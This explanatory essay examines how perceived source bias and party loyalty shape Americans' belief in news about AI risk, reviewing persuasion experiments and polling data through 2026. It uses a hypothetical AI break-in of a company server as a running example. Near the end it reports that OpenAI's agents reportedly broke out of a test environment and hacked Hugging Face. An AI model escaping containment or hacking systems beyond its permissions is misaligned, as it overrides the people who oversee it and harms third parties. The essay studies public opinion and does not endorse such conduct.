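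American courts rely on a similar idea when they admit some secondhand testimony because the original speaker said something damaging to himself. For AI risk, the idea suggests that a skeptic should take a break-in more seriously if the developer admits it or an outlet that usually celebrates AI reports it. A source that knows nothing about the subject is still unpersuasive, whichever way it leans. The listener also has to know the source's interest, which people dispute when, for example, AI company leaders warn that their own technology is dangerous.

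### How well the model predicts people's answers

Young and de-Wit tested the model on British adults. They invented a democracy so that real party loyalties would not affect the answers. In the first study, 145 people read six short dialogues between two characters, James and Anne. James tells Anne that a new government policy will help or harm the country, and says who told him. Anne has no opinion beforehand. The source is either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and supports the government, opposes it or is neutral. Participants rated each source's bias, leaning and expertise, and later said what Anne should believe after each dialogue.

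The researchers put each participant's own ratings into the model without adjusting it to improve the fit. The correlation between the predictions and individual answers was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. Across the 12 combinations of source and message, the model explained 95% of the variation in average answers, and no predicted average was off by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. Averages smooth out individual differences, so the 0.61 correlation better indicates how well the model would predict one reader's reaction.

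People found biased sources more persuasive when they spoke against their own side. The older models can't produce this result because they don't represent which side a source is on. The new model underestimated the effect by about 3.5 points and overestimated the advantage of neutral sources by about 4 points.

The second study, with 724 people, also tested what they would infer about a source from its claims. In the scenario, Rob first learns what neutral experts found about a tax policy. Jen then shows him the front page of the Enquirer, a newspaper he has never heard of, which calls the policy either an economic miracle or a disaster. Finally, he sees an Enquirer front page about a crime policy, about which he has no other evidence.

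| What participants judged | Correlation with the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| Which side the newspaper favored | 0.58 |
| Whether the crime policy had worked | 0.51 |
| How expert the newspaper was | 0.38 |
| How biased the newspaper was | 0.16 |

The model predicted quite well which side people thought the Enquirer was on, but predicted poorly how biased they thought it was. Young and de-Wit suspect that people find it hard to rate bias without reference to a direction. When the Enquirer praised one policy and condemned the other, its second story was 11 points more persuasive than when it took the same line on both, whereas the model predicted a difference of only 3 points. When its first story contradicted the experts, its second was not significantly less persuasive, although the model predicted that it would be.

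These studies show that most people understand how bias weakens testimony. They don't show that people reason this way about their own party, because participants judged what a fictional person should believe about a fictional country. Participants in the first study were also unusually attentive, because the researchers excluded about a third of recruits for failing attention or memory checks. Including those who failed only the memory checks lowered the correlation to 0.54.

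### Smaller changes of mind, but no backlash

The difference between the two probabilities in the formula is (1 − *b*)*e*, which is never negative, so hearing a source assert a claim can never make the claim seem less likely to the reader. If he is certain that the source is biased towards the claim, or thinks it knows nothing, his belief doesn't change. This simplified account predicts that distrustful readers will change their beliefs less than trusting ones, but in the same direction. Backlash, in which readers come to believe the claim less after hearing it, would be evidence against the account.

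More complicated accounts allow exceptions. A listener who thinks a source knows the truth and says the opposite should move away from whatever it says. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, found that people can learn to do this. The researchers asked 123 Americans to imagine living on a planet and choosing between a blue policy and a green one, on the advice of news stations with five experts each. The experts at one station were usually wrong. After 28 rounds, each followed by the right answer, participants on average leaned towards the opposite of what that station recommended.

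A weak endorsement from a biased source can also count against a claim. At another station, each expert endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better. If only three of the five endorsed blue, the chance that blue was better was about 19%, because more of them would usually have endorsed it if it were better. A reader who thinks the Times is eager for AI disasters might similarly take a short, heavily qualified report on an inside page as a sign that nothing much happened. Few participants noticed the station's bias, though, and after seeing three endorsements out of five, the average participant put the chance that blue was better close to even.

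These exceptions would not explain backlash against a plain and confident report unless readers thought the newspaper was actively lying.

### Honest readers who stay apart

Two readers who both start at 20%, want only the truth and apply the same rule to the same Times report can still end up disagreeing. If one thinks the Times has little bias towards alarming AI stories and the other thinks it has a lot, the first moves to 45% and the second to 23%.

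Their opinions of the paper can also diverge. Suppose two readers agree that there is a 20% chance the Times is biased towards such stories, but one thinks the break-in is 20% likely and the other thinks it is 80% likely. After the report, the doubter puts the chance of bias at 49% and the believer puts it at 25%. The doubter's estimate rises more because bias would explain why the paper printed something he thought improbable. He will trust its next AI story less as a result. Young and de-Wit suggest that partisans could drift apart in this way over many stories without any wish to defend their party.

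The doubter and the believer can also come to disagree about the paper's expertise. On the same inputs, the doubter's estimate of the chance that the paper is expert falls from 80% to 71%, while the believer's rises to 85%. The same process may have contributed to the disagreement over the climate scientist's expertise in the experiment by Kahan and his colleagues, but they found differences far larger than 14 points. Honest inference could produce differences that large only if people started with much firmer and more opposed views about the climate, as many Americans may well have done.

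Readers may also disagree about whether several reports are independent. Suppose three newspapers report the break-in and a reader thinks each has little bias. If he thinks they investigated separately, his belief rises from 20% to about 90%. If he thinks two of them copied the third, it rises only to 45%. Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025), in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence*, argue that such disagreements can move even rational people's beliefs further apart. A Republican who thinks the national press acts as one body has a reason to count many reports as one, whether or not he is right about the press.

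Perceived bias may also explain why people follow party leaders. Barber and Pope found that Republicans moved towards whichever policy they heard Trump supported. The usual explanation is loyalty, but Young and de-Wit point out that people may follow their party's leader because they have agreed with him before and therefore think he is less biased than his opponents.

### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

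The effect of perceived bias is hard to isolate with real newspapers, because people who think the Times is biased differ from its admirers in many other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, avoided this problem by varying perceived bias in an experiment. The 2,144 American participants each believed at least one economic claim that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

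Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided people into four groups. The first saw no message. The second saw a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The third read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing political side. The fourth read this too, along with facts linking Sam Altman, chief executive of the company that makes ChatGPT, to the other party. They also saw a photograph of him with one of that party's leading politicians.

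With no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the message about training data and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the messages reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The plausible range for the second figure is 16% to 40%. With no message, 34% of people gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22% after the longer one.

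The inference account predicts this pattern. People who thought the chatbot favored their opponents still changed their views by most of the amount that others did, and on average there was no backlash. The general warning made almost no difference, which is harder to explain. In the worked example, a source with a heavy bias in an unknown direction moves the reader only slightly more than one biased towards the claim, so if the general warning had convinced people that ChatGPT was biased, it should have noticeably reduced persuasion. Perhaps it didn't convince them, since it also mentioned the designers' efforts to make the answers balanced.

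Strong partisans did not respond significantly more to the messages than weak ones, and neither did people who especially disliked the other party. That doesn't fit well with identity-protective reasoning, because these people should have had the most to protect. But comparisons between subgroups are less precise than the main result and could miss a moderate difference.

In the transcripts, people who saw the longer message wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning better than it fits people losing interest in a source they distrust. But someone who has just learned that an adviser is biased also has good reason to question it harder, so I would not put much weight on the transcripts.

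In the journal version, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison note that the 28% reduction is larger than studies of party cues would suggest. The effect on news about AI risk could be larger or smaller. People can partly judge an economic argument themselves, but they have to trust a newspaper's account of what happened on a company's server.

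### Perceptions of bias may themselves protect the group

Defenders of the identity-protective view can accept all of the arithmetic and ask where *b* comes from. Some judgments of bias rest on real evidence, as when Republicans thought the science journal Nature more biased after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden. But a Republican may also judge the Times biased so that he can ignore stories he dislikes, and his reasoning after that could be perfectly Bayesian and still serve his group.

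Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, puts this reply in mathematical form. He supposes that a person settles on the set of conclusions θ that maximizes

log *f*(θ | *s*) + *v*(θ),

where *f* is how plausible the conclusions are given the news *s*, and *v* is how much the person wants to hold them. People care about some conclusions for their own sake, such as whether a politician they like is honest. They care about others only because their beliefs have to fit together. Hardly anyone longs for a newspaper to be biased. But if the newspaper calls the politician corrupt, a supporter can keep both his good opinion of her and a coherent view of the world by deciding that it is.

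The worked example shows how easily this could happen. The reader who saw little bias in the Times has four possible combinations of beliefs after reading about the break-in:

| Is the story true? | Is the paper biased? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 39% |
| Yes | No | 35% |
| No | No | 16% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |

The two most plausible possibilities are that the story is accurate and the Times is fair, and that the story is false and the Times is biased. They are almost equally plausible, so a reader who mildly wishes the story were true or false could settle on whichever one fits that wish. The reader would then tell a pollster that his opinion of the Times explains his opinion of the story, although the wish came first.

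### Telling inference from motivated reasoning

Both accounts compare people's reasoning with that of an honest Bayesian. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning by contrast with a simple Bayesian model in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*. But an honest Bayesian also uses what she already believes. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* points out that prior opinions should have some influence on how people treat new evidence, and that the question is whether they have too much influence or the wrong kind. Finding that Republicans and Democrats react differently to the same article therefore doesn't show whether either group has departed from honest Bayesian reasoning.

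*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) examines when people who reason correctly could seem to change their beliefs irrationally because they view the source differently. It shows that incomplete trust produces a different pattern of belief changes than the standard rules for irrational updating do. Researchers could in principle look for that pattern, but they would probably need many judgments from each person, and most polls collect only one.

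Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, used a simpler test. He asked Americans to estimate numerical facts, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, by giving the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was above or below their guess, and estimated the chance that it came from "True News", which was always right, rather than "Fake News", which was always wrong. Because they thought both directions were equally likely, the direction of the message should not have affected their estimate of that chance.

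The 987 people who passed the attention checks could improve their chances of a $10 bonus by answering accurately. Those who preferred one of the parties still rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics and was wider among stronger partisans. A repeat of the experiment a year later confirmed the main results. On political topics, people also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones. False messages pointed further in the direction in which people were already wrong, and that direction often suited their party.

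This is good evidence that wishes affect whom people trust, because the design rules out the honest explanations. But 9 points is a modest effect, and the sources had no names or histories. People have years of experience with the Times, and might honestly draw opposite conclusions from it. We can't tell from Thaler's result how much of the 73-point party gap in net trust in the Times comes from wishful thinking.

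In a more direct test of Little's idea, Avtar and Ballyk (*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, 2026) gave people news that bore on their self-image and asked how likely it was to have come from the more informative of two sources. People's answers shifted in the direction that flattered them, especially when knowing the source mattered more for what they should conclude. The same may happen with party loyalty, but the experiment concerned people's views of themselves.

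Other evidence suggests that people's judgments of bias are honest. If perceived bias is an inference, it should change when people find out which sources were right. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), partisans at first favored their own side's sources but came to trust accurate sources from either party after receiving feedback. Paying them for accuracy did not change how they learned, according to the paper's abstract, which suggests that they already wanted to be right. By contrast, *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reports that people revised their political beliefs in a nearly Bayesian way after fact-checks but were slower to revise their trust in sources, particularly when the fact-checks were politically unwelcome.

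The quality of the feedback may matter, since a partisan can also distrust a fact-checker. In a second experiment by Schulz and colleagues, 111 people learned about the news stations only from another panel of experts, which was sometimes wrong. They learned more slowly, and on average they did not adjust for the bias of the station that favored blue. Feedback on news about AI risk is often unreliable in the same way, and feedback on forecasts comes only much later. A reader who wrongly thinks a newspaper exaggerates the dangers of AI could keep thinking so for years, even if he has no wish to.

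Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) compared identity protection and differences in what partisans know as explanations for partisan beliefs, and concluded that knowing the facts is only part of the explanation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a decisive experiment must change people's desire to reach a conclusion, and that earlier studies have not done this cleanly.

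For AI risk, researchers could give all participants the same accuracy record for an unfamiliar outlet and the same report of a break-in. They could then tell a random half that the report helps their own party's bill and the rest that it helps the other party's. If the second group judged the outlet more biased, party loyalty would be the likely reason. The outlet would need to have no known political leaning, because otherwise learning whom the report helps would give even an honest reader a reason to change his estimate of *d*.

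Another experiment could use a source from the reader's own side that makes an unwelcome claim, such as a conservative outlet reporting an AI break-in as grounds for federal regulation. On the inference account, a Republican should find the report especially convincing, because the outlet is arguing against its usual bias. If he is instead protecting his group, he should resist the report whoever publishes it, because its content threatens the group.

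## The view that the same evidence moves both parties

A Republican can dislike the Times, think it biased and still learn something from its report of the escaped AI system. The political scientist Alexander Coppock thinks people usually respond to evidence this way. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), he argues from 23 survey experiments that the same evidence moves opposed groups in the same direction by similar amounts. If he is right, the worry that Republicans will reject news about AI risk is mostly misplaced.

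Suppose 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans believe that an AI system could break into a company's server without human help, and that reading a detailed report raises both figures by 5 points. The party gap is 15 points before and after. A pollster who saw only the later figures might conclude that Republicans had dismissed the report, although it persuaded just as many of them. In general,

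gap afterwards = gap beforehand + (δ<sub>D</sub> − δ<sub>R</sub>),

where δ<sub>D</sub> and δ<sub>R</sub> are the changes that the report causes among Democrats and Republicans. Under parallel persuasion the two are about equal. If Republicans discount the source, δ<sub>R</sub> is smaller than δ<sub>D</sub> but still positive, and the gap grows. Backlash requires δ<sub>R</sub> to be negative.

Coppock admits that the effects are not exactly equal, since a large enough experiment will often show some difference between groups. He defends two weaker claims, that the effects are similar and that backlash is rare. None of the experiments in his book showed any backlash. He also cites a book by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and also found no backlash.

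The belief that evidence drives people further apart comes in large part from a 1979 experiment on capital punishment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Guess and Coppock (2020) redesigned it to assign evidence to people at random, and ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. In all three experiments, people's views moved in the direction of the evidence they saw.

Coppock thinks researchers have often confused disliking a message with being unmoved by it. In an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for Trump's border wall throughout Thanksgiving dinner. Her liking for her uncle falls from 90 to 8 out of 100, and her support for the wall falls from 2 to 1. But her support for other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25, because some of what he said about security made sense. She would probably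 tell a pollster that he hadn't changed her mind about anything.

Her support for the wall fell because she now associates it even more with people she dislikes. Coppock treats this as a response to a group cue, which is a message about who supports what. He does not claim that group cues move everyone the same way.

### An op-ed from one side

Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby tested an article with an obvious political side. Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, had argued in The Wall Street Journal for a flat income tax of 14.5%. A randomly assigned group read his 1,000-word op-ed, and a control group read nothing. Both groups then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7.

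| Participants | Change among Republicans | Change among Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 people from an online job site | +1.13 | +0.54 | 0.59 |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 | 0.23 |

Both parties moved towards Paul's position, which counts against backlash. But "similar amounts" fits the first row poorly, because Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, and the margins of error are small enough that the difference is probably real. The gap between the parties was already more than one point, and the op-ed widened it by about 0.6 points.

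Democrats could have produced this result by discounting a Republican senator or by giving him a fair hearing and finding his arguments less appealing. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because everyone who read the op-ed knew Paul had written it. It is much better evidence against backlash than against source discounting. The inference account also predicts little backlash against a plain and confident message, so it differs from Coppock's view mainly on how much less a distrustful reader will move.

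The researchers asked the same people again ten days later. Among those from the job site, 80% of the effect remained for Republicans and 58% for Democrats. Less than half remained among the policy professionals. Across Coppock's experiments, an op-ed, video or summary of research typically moves opinion by about 5 percentage points, and a third to a half of that remains after ten days. The one experiment that followed people for 30 days showed no further decline after the tenth.

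### When the party leader disagrees

Coppock's readers mostly saw evidence without hearing what their own leaders thought of it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging*, tested whether people disregard evidence when their leader disagrees with it. The study surveyed more than 5,000 Americans in September 2021, all of them Republicans who had voted for Trump or Democrats who had voted for Biden. The survey covered 24 issues, including tariffs, foreign aid and the death penalty, and each person gave an opinion on five of them.

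Before answering, people saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Republicans read that a 2014 Senate report had found waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them were also told that Trump supported waterboarding. If loyalty makes people less responsive to evidence, the message should have had less effect on those who were told Trump's view.

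It had about the same effect. The result held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the data and got the same result. Rand and Tappin write in MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that they had expected people to be less receptive.

Leaders' positions still often moved people more than the messages did, and the two effects seemed to add together. Suppose a leader's position lowers concern about AI by 8 points and a report raises it by 5. Republicans who hear both will end up 3 points less concerned than those who hear neither, even though the report raised their concern as much as anyone's. If Trump's description of extinction fears as a hoax lowered Republican concern, that wouldn't show that Republicans had stopped responding to evidence.

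The experiment varied whether people knew their leader's view, not who had written the message, so it tests loyalty to a leader more directly than distrust of a newspaper. It also gave the leader's position without any supporting argument. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), a summary from MIT's business school, points out that people outside an experiment often get the position along with justifications and talking points from partisan media. A Fox News host who argued, with reasons, that the AI break-in was exaggerated might weaken the report's effect even if a bare statement of Trump's opinion would not.

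### Endorsements and information during the pandemic

Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, compared messages about who supports something with messages about facts and official guidance. They ran ten experiments on COVID-19 with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. The table shows some of the effects, in percentage points, on willingness to get a vaccine or booster, or on support for a mask rule.

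| Message | When | Average change | Pattern by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine | October 2020 | −9.2 | Down among Democrats, up among strong Republicans |
| Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, endorses a vaccine | October 2020 | +5.5 | No clear difference |
| Biden endorses the vaccine (unvaccinated people only) | Spring 2021 | −9.7 | No clear difference |
| The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) recommends masks only for unvaccinated people | June 2021 | +6.0 | No clear difference |
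| The CDC recommends masks for everyone | September 2021 | +1.5 | No clear difference |
| Facts about a winter surge and boosters | Late 2022 | More than +8 | No clear difference |

Politicians' endorsements produced backlash. Democrats became less willing to take a vaccine when they heard Trump had endorsed it, although the vaccine was the same. A senator's warning about AI combines an endorsement with evidence, so it could divide people even if the evidence alone would not.

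The mask results are the most surprising, because the only addition was the phrase "Following CDC recommendations" beside one of the answers, which names a source but gives no evidence about masks. Republicans responded to it about as much as Democrats did, at a time when the two parties disagreed strongly about masks. People can evidently take guidance from an official body without dividing along party lines, though the effect in September was tiny.

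Baxter-King and colleagues tested how similar the parties' responses were. They could rule out a party difference of more than 5 points for the CDC's guidance, but could rule out one of more than 10 points in only three of the five experiments on information. The effects themselves were mostly below 10 points, so a fair amount of source discounting remains possible. Several messages moved neither party, which the researchers also count as a parallel response.

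### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Most of these experiments used a short message in a survey. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla instead changed what people watched for a month. They used television viewing records to find regular Fox News viewers who watched almost no CNN. Of the roughly 800 they selected, 92% were Republicans, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022). These viewers watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week.

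Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the researchers offered 304 of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and left the other 459 to watch what they liked. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week from August 31 to September 25, 2020, at a cost of about $87 a week each. The researchers quizzed them regularly to check that they were watching.

The paid viewers remained conservative, but their answers to several questions differed from the control group's. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the viewers became more supportive of voting by mail and more critical of Trump. They were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots, and more likely to agree that Fox would not report a mistake by Trump. Their views on policing, climate change and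 race hardly changed.

They learned from CNN without coming to like it any better, which suggests that people can learn from sources they don't trust. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, notes that the result contradicts the simple prediction that unwelcome news makes partisans hold their views more firmly.

Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to what each network left out. During that month, Fox said almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than elsewhere, so its regular viewers had hardly heard this fact, let alone rejected it. But the paid group watched less Fox as well as more CNN, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the change.

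Two months after the payments ended, most of the paid viewers were watching Fox again and their opinions had almost completely reverted. Everyone in the study had agreed beforehand to watch a different network for at least an hour a week, and the most hostile viewers presumably refused.

### Headlines about AI risk

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the closest test of this kind on AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

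In each experiment, one randomly chosen group saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic danger. A second group saw five about its present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more inclined to think AI could cause one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, or 6% to 7% of the scale. Coppock describes effects of about this size as typical. Among participants in June who used a scale from 1 to 10 instead, the average rose by 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

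They found no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe distracted people from present harms. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction and did not appear again in June. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so.

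Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by political ideology but reported results only for everyone together, so it is unclear whether the headlines moved Republicans and Democrats equally. An average rise of 0.28 could come from equal shifts in both parties, or from a rise of 0.56 among Democrats and none among Republicans. Their data are public, so other researchers could check. The results show that a few headlines can raise concern about AI catastrophe, which is necessary for parallel persuasion but doesn't establish it. The experiments took place more than two years before Trump called such fears a hoax.

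### Changing the author's label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) reported results by party in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, which tested messages written by AI, not about AI. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or allowing research on climate geoengineering. They told a random third that an expert AI model had written the message, another third that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

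In the AI-label group, 95% of people believed the label, compared with 89% in the human-label group. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The increase was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, but this was not statistically significant, and there was no significant difference by party. Among older people, however, the AI label seemed to reduce support by about 3 points.

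This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that ChatGPT became 28% less persuasive when people read that it favored the other party, but the experiment can't quite rule out a reduction that large. The AI label's effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.8, and a loss of 2.9 would be about 30% of the average effect. The labels also gave people little reason to discount the message, because both described the author as an expert and neither suggested a political side. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which the parties were not strongly divided.

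*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* varied the messenger's party in a study of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Republicans trusted a Republican messenger 1.03 points more than a Democratic one on a scale from 0 to 10, but their support for the technology was only 0.37 points higher when the messenger was Republican. For Democrats, the differences were 1.26 and 0.41. In both groups, the messenger's party affected trust in the messenger about three times as much as support for the technology, so predicting support from the trust ratings would have greatly overestimated the party effect.

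### Avoiding a source and disbelieving it

Participants in these experiments had to read or watch things they might otherwise have ignored. *Not Getting the Message on Climate* (Carnes and Henderson, 2025) shows how much this can matter. A nonprofit that promotes conservative answers to climate change mailed postcards based on messages that had worked in earlier survey experiments. The postcards had no detectable effect on recipients' views. The same postcards changed minds in a survey, but only when the researchers made people pay attention to them. Adding an eye-catching scratch-off panel to the postcards didn't help, according to *Why Climate Messages Fail*, a summary of the study.

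Distrust could therefore affect beliefs about AI mostly by affecting what people read. If a share *x* of a party's supporters read a report, and reading it raises their belief by δ, the party's average belief rises by *x*δ. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans read the Times's report, and it raises belief by 5 points among readers of both parties. Average belief then rises by 3 points among Democrats and 1 point among Republicans, so the party gap grows by 2 points even though no Republican who read the report discounted it.

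Parallel persuasion can't explain why the parties' opinions differ. Coppock suspects that the main causes are group cues and unequal exposure to information. Broockman paid Fox viewers to watch another channel, and they went back to Fox when the payments stopped. He told PolitiFact that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences "don't want to watch alternatives."

Most of the Republicans in Shin's survey had recently got political information from traditional media, so avoidance is far from complete. But a person could easily do that and never see a particular story about AI. Avoiding a source and disbelieving it may also have the same cause. A Republican who thinks CNN invents things has little reason to watch it, though he might still believe some of it if he were made to watch.

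If pollsters ask only whether people believe an AI system escaped, they can't distinguish people who heard the report and doubted it from people who never heard it. They could first ask whether people had heard about the incident, but those who had would differ from the rest in other ways. Experiments in which people choose among outlets measure avoidance more directly.

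## Has belief in AI risk divided by party?

For several years Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they disbelieved or avoided news about its risks. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021 and 2023, the share who were more concerned than excited was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

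Among Democrats, the share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it was about 59% in 2023, judging by its 9-point fall since then. Concern rose in both parties between 2021 and 2023, as ChatGPT made AI a constant subject of news, and the gap between them barely changed. Coppock would expect this parallel rise if both parties were responding to the same events. After 2023, Republicans became less concerned and Democrats slightly more concerned.

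The change of president in January 2025 may have contributed to the fall in Republican concern. In a separate Pew survey that March, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Republicans who trust a Republican government to regulate AI have less reason to worry about it. But the 2023 and 2025 figures don't show when Republican concern began to fall, so this explanation is a guess.

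### Other questions before the autumn of 2026

Pew asked about a general feeling. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, who run a poll at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked about a much graver harm, a threat to the future of humanity. They found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would pose such a threat. They had expected the parties to divide over strict government regulation of AI, which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favored.

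The parties differed by 12 points on regulation, which seems too large a gap to support the study's description of them as being of one mind. Party had no significant effect after adjustment for ideology, age and other characteristics. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology also removes much of the effect of party.

The smallest gap between the parties comes from a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, in which 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*).

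The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, asked several questions in February and March 2026 and repeated them in June and July. Each round had roughly 1,300 respondents, 1,241 of whom took part in both. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans in the second round expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. The gap was much larger on regulation, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

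Only questions that pollsters have repeated word for word can show whether the parties are moving apart. The table gives the Democratic figure first, and a negative gap means Republicans were more worried.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023: 46%, 59% | June 2025: 51%, 50% | −13 to +1 |
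| AI will affect the country negatively (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026: 45%, 38% | June–July 2026: 41%, 36% | +7 to +5 |
| Government has regulated AI too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026: 77%, 53% | June–July 2026: 80%, 58% | +24 to +22 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026: 57%, 39% | June–July 2026: 69%, 54% | +18 to +15 |

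Opposition to data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need, rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in about four months. People can evidently change their minds about AI quickly without dividing further by party. But data centers are also a local nuisance, and people can hear about them from neighbors and local papers.

The gap between the parties on the pace of AI may have grown during the summer. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a late July YouGov poll that appears to have used the same question, the figures were 68% and 56%. The gap grew from 5 points to 12 because the share fell more among Republicans. An early May YouGov (2026) poll with slightly different wording had shown a gap of 9 points.

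Liberals and conservatives have also moved apart in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. These figures are for ideological groups rather than parties, but the two overlap heavily.

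### The autumn of 2026

In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online community where people share AI models (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In September, more people inside the industry warned publicly about extinction. One researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned over the danger, and another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in favor of a slowdown. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also agreed that companies should pace development, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

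On September 14, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The next day, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the right, appeared at a Washington forum with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to demand a stronger response to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Later that month, Trump met company leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

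Trump then softened his tone. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Republicans looking to their leaders for cues therefore heard different things from Trump in different months, and from Trump and Bannon within two days.

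Politico's poll ran from September 13 to 15, before and after the remark, and grouped people by their 2024 vote. Blaze Media reports that 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. On the left, 72% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% on the right. Support for pausing development was 58% on the left and 44% on the right.

In a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation (*Trump and AI*, 2026). Among Republicans, 40% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Many of his own supporters evidently had no firm view of his policy, so they could hardly have adopted it.

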